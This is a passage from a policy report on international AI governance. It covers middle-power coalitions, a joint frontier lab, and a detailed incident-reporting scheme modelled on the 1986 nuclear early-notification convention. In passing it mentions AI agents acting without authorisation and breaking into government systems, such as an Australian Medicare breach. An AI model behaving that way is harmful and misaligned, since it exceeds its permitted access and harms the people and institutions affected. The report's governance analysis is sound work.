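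Much of this would speed up frontier development, because more data centres and customers would give American developers more computing power and revenue. Carrying out the threat would strengthen China. The plan calls for demanding a slowdown only later, if the United States seems about to dominate everyone, and concedes that Washington may refuse. Conjecture and ControlAI propose nearly the opposite, a coalition that would stop buying AI services from non-members.

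The two aims also give countries different incentives to stay in a coalition. Access can be limited to members, so a country that leaves may lose it, although Washington can easily offer that country the same access privately. A limit on dangerous training is a public good, so a country would benefit from it even if it took a private deal and left the bargaining to others. A safety coalition therefore has a worse free-rider problem, unless the country that leaves holds a control point the others can't do without.

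A government that wants both guaranteed access to advanced AI and independent safety tests has to decide which one it would give up. If Washington offered South Korea guaranteed access on condition that it stopped demanding the tests, for example, Seoul would risk losing the offer by using its memory chip exports to press for both. The aims partly overlap, because a supply contract could require the developer to admit the buyer's testers and warn the buyer about serious incidents. These terms are modest, but they would be useful to a customer as well as a safety regulator.

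### A joint frontier laboratory

After the June export order, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* what middle powers would need to build a frontier model themselves. He says the numbers are rough, but they show where the money would go.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300bn |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | $80bn |
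| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying existing AI companies or their best teams | $25bn |
| Renting and taking over computers until the new ones are ready | $25bn |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13bn |
| Foreign AI coding agents | $3bn |

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because each might prefer its own arrangement with Washington. Governments couldn't reclaim most of the money they committed if they left. If all went well, the laboratory might have a frontier model within about two years.

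The project would need American chips throughout. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", under which members would withhold lithography machines and materials if Washington stopped the chip sales. Nvidia, which depends on those supplies, would then have a reason to lobby for the project. Without South Korea, however, members could not withhold most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They would also lose leverage that they might otherwise have used to bargain for safety.

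The project's effect on safety is uncertain. Governments could study their own frontier model without asking Washington, and they might have more influence over shared rules. But the laboratory would also be another competitor, under great pressure to catch up before its funders lost patience. It would also be an extremely expensive way to gain testing expertise, since one per cent of the project's budget would pay for Britain's AI Security Institute for about sixty years.

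Leicht doesn't expect governments to try it, and he sees no point in a cheaper laboratory that stays several months behind. If Washington restricts access to the best models, that laboratory's models won't replace them, and if Washington allows access, importing models is cheaper. The blogger guywj replies that countries should first try pooling their control points. This needs a similar coalition and could fail in the same way, but it would cost far less and show whether the members could stay together.

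According to Brookings, shared industrial projects can hold a coalition together through mutual benefit, without threats to withhold supplies. Countries would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and binding commitments by governments to buy would give them a reason to stay. Even this approach would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European sources of funding could provide only tens of billions.

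The United States could put pressure on such a coalition before it built anything. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. China's new AI organisation was the immediate target, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a group of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

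### Accepting dependence and investing in adoption

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This strategy needs no coalition and doesn't provoke Washington. It could bring benefits quickly, since countries would be using models that already exist.

This approach depends on somebody else continuing to supply the models. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary lists as an open question which contracts, technology and institutions could guarantee access, and the June order made that question much more urgent. The summary also leaves open how a country would support displaced workers as income moves to investors and to the countries that build the models.

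In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends making several different import deals and keeping some less advanced models at home. These precautions would reduce the harm from a cut-off, but a single American order could apply to every contract with an American company. Caffarra (2026) goes further in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, arguing that tying European industry to American laboratories would only increase the laboratories' hold over it.

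Adoption does little to make frontier models safer. It gives governments practical knowledge of how models fail, and big customers can ask for better terms. But a country whose hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model would find it hard to give that model up over a safety dispute. A government that adopts one would be better off settling its safety terms before it becomes dependent.

### States with little to bargain with

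Poorer countries have fewer choices. Leicht and Ball observe that the least developed countries lack the working economies and bureaucracies that AI can transform in middle powers. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, despite their size, could become sources of data, testing grounds or customers for surveillance systems in someone else's strategy. For a country like Nigeria, with some 220 million people but little say in decisions about AI, the immediate problem is joining the discussion before others settle the rules.

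Some countries can use the rivalry between the two powers as leverage. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, and this year it joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. It also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia. But Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that the State Department has since said trusted partners in Pax Silica can't substantively take part in initiatives with a competing vision. A country without minerals or spare electricity would find it even harder to resist such pressure.

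A coalition of richer middle powers could leave poorer countries worse off. If it bargained for access, outsiders would get nothing from the deal. If it restricted exports to non-members, as Conjecture and ControlAI propose, a poor country that stayed out might lose hardware even though it had never tried to build a frontier model. The population threshold would give large developing countries some influence over those terms, but small ones would have very little.

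Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested considering a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the UN's approach to climate change. Every country could take part, whatever it supplied to the AI industry. The United States could still refuse to join, and poorer countries would have no way to make it reconsider.

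## Assembling a coalition: a worked case on incident reporting

Cross-border reporting of serious AI incidents is a sensible first project for a coalition. It doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI, and the governments behind the September and Paris texts have already endorsed the idea. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international registry of significant incidents, according to the news agency Report (*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

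Few countries have many rules on incident reporting to connect to such a registry. Schwab and colleagues recorded 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and confirmed that there was none in 78 cases. Australia and Britain each have more than 40 provisions on AI, but only two in each country concern serious incidents.

### How Chernobyl produced a treaty

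Governments have built a warning system quickly before. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, several wanted a treaty on nuclear accidents. Others expected the negotiations to take too long, so the IAEA drew up voluntary guidelines instead, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the accident, while fallout spread across Europe. According to the IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986), the agency's Board decided on 21 May to convene a drafting group. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, 94 delegations adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident by consensus.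 The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that fifty countries, including both superpowers, signed it immediately.

The negotiators could move quickly because they started from the guidelines, which the Soviet Union had helped to write. Governments with nuclear power plants also wanted to restore public confidence in the plants. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so a month later.

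The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires governments to report accidents that could affect safety in another country. If such an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, the government responsible must notify that country and the IAEA "forthwith". It must then send what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather, and keep this information up to date. Every member names a contact point that is available at all times. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

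The convention now has 136 parties, among them the United States, China and Russia, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The convention's practical value comes largely from the IAEA's work to support it. The agency organises drills and runs a 24-hour emergency centre, which also handles events outside the convention's scope. In a 2005 drill, governments practised exchanging information about an imaginary accident at a Romanian power plant.

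The system failed in 2017, when monitoring stations in at least fourteen European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally found in air. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, reported in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that simulations pointed to the southern Urals in Russia. The convention required the source country to notify the IAEA, but no country had done so. A later study named Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, as the most likely source, but Russia's state nuclear company has always denied that anything happened there, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. ENSREG, a group of European regulators, regretted that an international inquiry had ended without a joint conclusion.

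The amounts that reached France were harmless, so a government could have argued that the release fell below the treaty's threshold. A vague threshold makes it easier to avoid reporting. Europe knew that something had happened because its instruments detected the radiation, but Australia had no such warning of the Medicare breach. An AI scheme would therefore depend much more on developers to find and report their own incidents.

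### Defining a reportable incident

Existing definitions mostly start from harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, covers events in which AI caused real-world harm or very nearly did. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
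- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Medicare breach, which did little direct harm, is a good test of these definitions. It would qualify under the European definition only if it breached privacy rights, which lawyers could dispute. The warning system that the United States proposed to China would probably have missed it too, because the proposal covers incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Yet Australia had good reason to want a warning, because an agent that breaks into one government system may break into another.

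The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations offer a better model. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites them alongside the 1986 convention. Under the regulations, governments assess whether an outbreak has serious effects, is unusual, could spread abroad, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must report the outbreak within 24 hours, even if no one has died.

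An AI scheme could manage with three questions.

1. Did one or more AI systems act without authorisation, or cause or nearly cause serious harm?
2. Have the effects reached another country, or could they?
3. Is the incident still going on, or could the same flaw soon cause another?

A developer that answers yes to the first two questions would report within 15 days of learning about the incident. If the answer to the third is also yes, or is unknown, it would send a warning within 24 hours. California already uses these time limits, so its developers could keep much of their existing procedure. Even under the 15-day deadline, Australia would have received the Medicare report two weeks sooner.

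The first question covers "one or more" systems because several systems can cause an incident together. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised draft European guidelines for assuming that a single system causes each incident. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. No single company could have explained that crash, so the registry should let several companies file partial reports on the same event.

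A first warning can be short. Under the 1986 convention, a government reports only the information it has at the time. An AI developer could begin by reporting the model involved, the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped, and whom to call. The full report could follow the EU's code of practice, under which companies describe the chain of events, the harm, their response and the root cause, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

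Near misses need a separate reporting channel. Companies can learn a lot from them, but a strict deadline for reporting every one would make urgent warnings harder to spot. Companies could submit near-miss reports in batches, with a promise that regulators would not use the reports to punish them.

### Assigning the roles

Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and Anthropic found its first three only when it searched its records. The scheme therefore needs developers to search their logs regularly and outsiders to check how they search. It also needs legal duties, offices that receive warnings, a registry, and experts who can work out what went wrong. The assignments below are judgements based on what each candidate has already done.

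| Task | Best-placed actors | What they would have to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and send reports | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Staff, and access for an outsider who checks the search |
| Make reporting compulsory | The EU, then Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan | Laws with penalties, and permission to share reports abroad |
| Receive warnings | One office in each country | A named contact on duty day and night |
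| Run the registry | Singapore | Secure systems and a small permanent staff |
| Analyse causes | Britain's AI Security Institute, with Japan's institute | Testers who can reproduce a failure |
| Guarantee the budget | The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada | Funding for several years at a time |
| Recruit members | Norway and Finland | Diplomats' time |

None of this is expensive for governments. After Chernobyl the IAEA raised its entire nuclear safety budget from $6 million to $8 million a year. Each of the four funders in the table could afford to run a registry alone, so the coalition needs only one of them for funding. Having all four is still better, because the scheme would survive if one lost interest.

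Information is much harder to get, because neither superpower reliably receives it from its own developers. The September White House accord sets no reporting deadlines, and in China several agencies share responsibility for AI, according to the Slovenian analysis *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in Delo.

### Choosing the first members

A small group can start quickly, test the forms on minor incidents and correct mistakes before many governments depend on the scheme. The EU, Britain, Norway, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Australia would be enough, provided that the four American developers took part. OpenAI and Anthropic already support the Paris declaration, which, Global News reported, refers to early warning for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". European law may be the best way to bring in Google and Meta.

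The case for universal membership is that an AI agent can break into a computer anywhere, and countries that had no part in writing the rules may distrust them. But a long membership list can hide how few governments do any work. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that there are many international frameworks for AI, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones.

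Starting small and staying open to new members is the better choice. On the first day, the founders could publish the conditions for joining: naming a contact, passing on reports from local companies and taking part in a yearly drill. Kenya could meet these conditions as easily as Japan. The United States and China could each name a contact without joining, and use the registry as a backup to their own channel.

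### Voting and members' benefits

Consensus reassures rivals because nobody can outvote them, but it also keeps agreements modest. In 1986, for example, the Netherlands proposed that countries report every nuclear accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, even if no radiation seemed likely to cross a border. The conference referred the idea to the IAEA's Board for later discussion. Majority voting would let members update the definition of an incident as AI changes, but a government that lost an important vote might stop sending reports.

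Under the 1986 convention, two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, which then binds only those that accept it. An AI coalition could use the same compromise for new duties and settle routine matters, such as forms and drills, by simple majority. Sending a warning should not require a vote.

Members should share urgent warnings even with countries that haven't joined. The 1986 convention requires a government to notify any state that an accident may affect, whether or not that state is a member. The same rule makes sense for AI, because an agent could use a compromised computer in one country to attack another. Members could reserve detailed analyses, near-miss reports and training for countries that contribute. This would give others a reason to join and discourage free-riding without leaving anyone in danger.

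### A host that both rivals accept

The OECD has the most relevant experience. It runs an AI incident monitor and is developing a common reporting framework, according to its *AI risks and incidents*. But China isn't a member. The United States is very unlikely to send reports to China's new AI organisation in Shanghai, and the Trump administration is suspicious of anything resembling global governance by the UN.

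Singapore, whose prime minister has already proposed a pilot, is the most plausible alternative. China may still worry about Singapore's security ties with the United States. The registry could reduce that worry by employing staff from several countries, using the OECD's format and publishing its software for anyone to inspect. It should also hold as little sensitive material as possible, so that neither China nor the United States has to trust it very much.

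### Protecting sensitive data

An incident report can help an attacker if it describes an unrepaired flaw, and it may also reveal how a developer trains its models. The 1986 convention lets governments supply information in confidence, but that information can still leak. In October 2017 the IAEA shared the ruthenium measurements through an internal system, and somebody later leaked them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

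The safest approach is to divide each report into a warning, the technical evidence and a public summary. The warning would go to every affected government and contain only what it needs to protect itself. The developer would keep the technical evidence and show it only to those governments and a few cleared analysts. The summary would come out once the flaw was fixed. Companies would prefer to publish less, but without the summaries nobody outside could tell whether the scheme was working. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sensibly includes published records of specific incidents among its criteria for national reporting systems.

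### Planning for a withdrawal

The coalition should assume that one of its leaders will eventually leave. A funder is the easiest to replace, especially if members pay two years ahead. To prepare for the loss of Singapore as host, a second member could keep an encrypted copy of the registry and run one drill a year without Singapore. Members should also exchange contact details so they can warn each other directly, as the 1986 convention allows. The convention requires a year's notice from any state that leaves, which would be enough time to move a small office.

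The loss of American developers would be far more serious. Washington might tell them to stop reporting abroad, much as it told them in September to withhold new models from foreign testers. European law would still require reports on models sold in the EU, so the companies would face conflicting orders. Victims, cloud providers and whistleblowers could supply some of the missing information, but they couldn't replace the developers' logs. A better precaution is to make the scheme useful to Washington from the start by sending it warnings about foreign models that attack American systems.

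### Signs of failure

If reports stop, models may have become safer, or companies may have stopped reporting incidents. The coalition could check by comparing its registry with incidents that appear in the press, court cases and evaluators' findings. If journalists regularly hear about incidents before the coalition does, the scheme isn't working. Other signs of whether it works depend on how the members designed it.

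| Design choice | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Small group first | No new members join, or others set up a competing registry |
| Universal membership | Many contact points fail to answer during drills |
| Consensus | The definition stays the same after missing an obvious incident |
| Majority rule | Governments that lose a vote send fewer reports |
| Benefits for members only | Non-members learn of dangers too late to protect themselves |
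| Benefits for everyone | Countries read the analyses but contribute nothing |
| Neutral host | A rival reports only what is already public |
| Strict confidentiality | The same failure recurs at another company |

If a year passes without an urgent notice, members should also treat that as a warning sign and examine why several known incidents didn't meet the threshold.

### From reporting to a conditional treaty

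Limits on development would require more from every participant. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under close oversight, and governments would pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it as algorithms improve. Other proposals put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, all below the threshold in California's law. The institutes would examine each model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and inspectors would visit data centres.

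The treaty's most important condition is ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues say that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that governments should pause development if institutes determine that it does. When testers couldn't tell whether OpenAI's Astra was safe, the first rule would have stopped it and the second would have let it continue. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that current tests can't certify a system as safe, so the first rule, applied strictly, might stop every model above the threshold.

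Most of the choices made for incident reporting would change too.

- Membership: the United States and China would both have to join for the treaty to work, so a group of middle powers couldn't start it and wait for them.
- Decisions: an institute may get full access only to models from its own country. Others would have to accept its findings or persuade a rival to admit their testers, and neither power is likely to let a foreign majority halt its leading company.
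- Benefits: warnings and training would not compensate a country for slower development. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives.
- Withdrawal: a year's notice is harmless when a country leaves a registry, but a country leaving this treaty could use the year to prepare a large training run.

Scholefield and colleagues want incident reporting in place first, because the public and politicians may accept strict limits only after seeing concrete harm. That is a reasonable guess, given how the 1986 treaty came about. But the reports might also suggest that companies can handle most incidents, which would weaken the case for limits. And waiting for harm does little good if the first serious incident is catastrophic.

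### Acting without every country

One objection to any limit is that a country outside the agreement could ignore it and overtake the members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that control of chips, factories and cloud access can make up for missing members.

Under this proposal, members would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would monitor their own data centres so that nobody could rent them for a forbidden project, and would bar their citizens from funding or assisting dangerous research anywhere. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power and help paying for monitoring. Those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, and sabotage or seizure of their hardware if they came close to superintelligence.

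The team acknowledges several weaknesses. Monitoring is most expensive at the beginning, when few members share the cost and many countries remain outside. Researchers may move abroad, and a few experts could considerably help a country outside the coalition. Companies outside could undercut those that follow the rules. Better algorithms would also help outsiders, although the team thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage.

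These replies are fairly convincing when the outsider is a small country that imports its chips. They don't work if the United States or China stays out, so "without universal membership" still requires both countries. The team accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips must join. Past smuggling also suggests that chips would get past export controls.

The plan for withdrawal has a similar problem. A departing country would have twelve months to help disable its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. A government that left for unrelated reasons might cooperate, but one that left to build superintelligence would have strong reason to keep its chips.

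*The Coalition* (2025), by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, argues that rivals can work together when they face a common threat, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. It concedes that people may not see AI as a clear or external enemy. Another difficulty is that the Soviet Union, which had signed a pact with Germany in 1939, joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it in 1941. A halt to superintelligence would have to begin before any attack.
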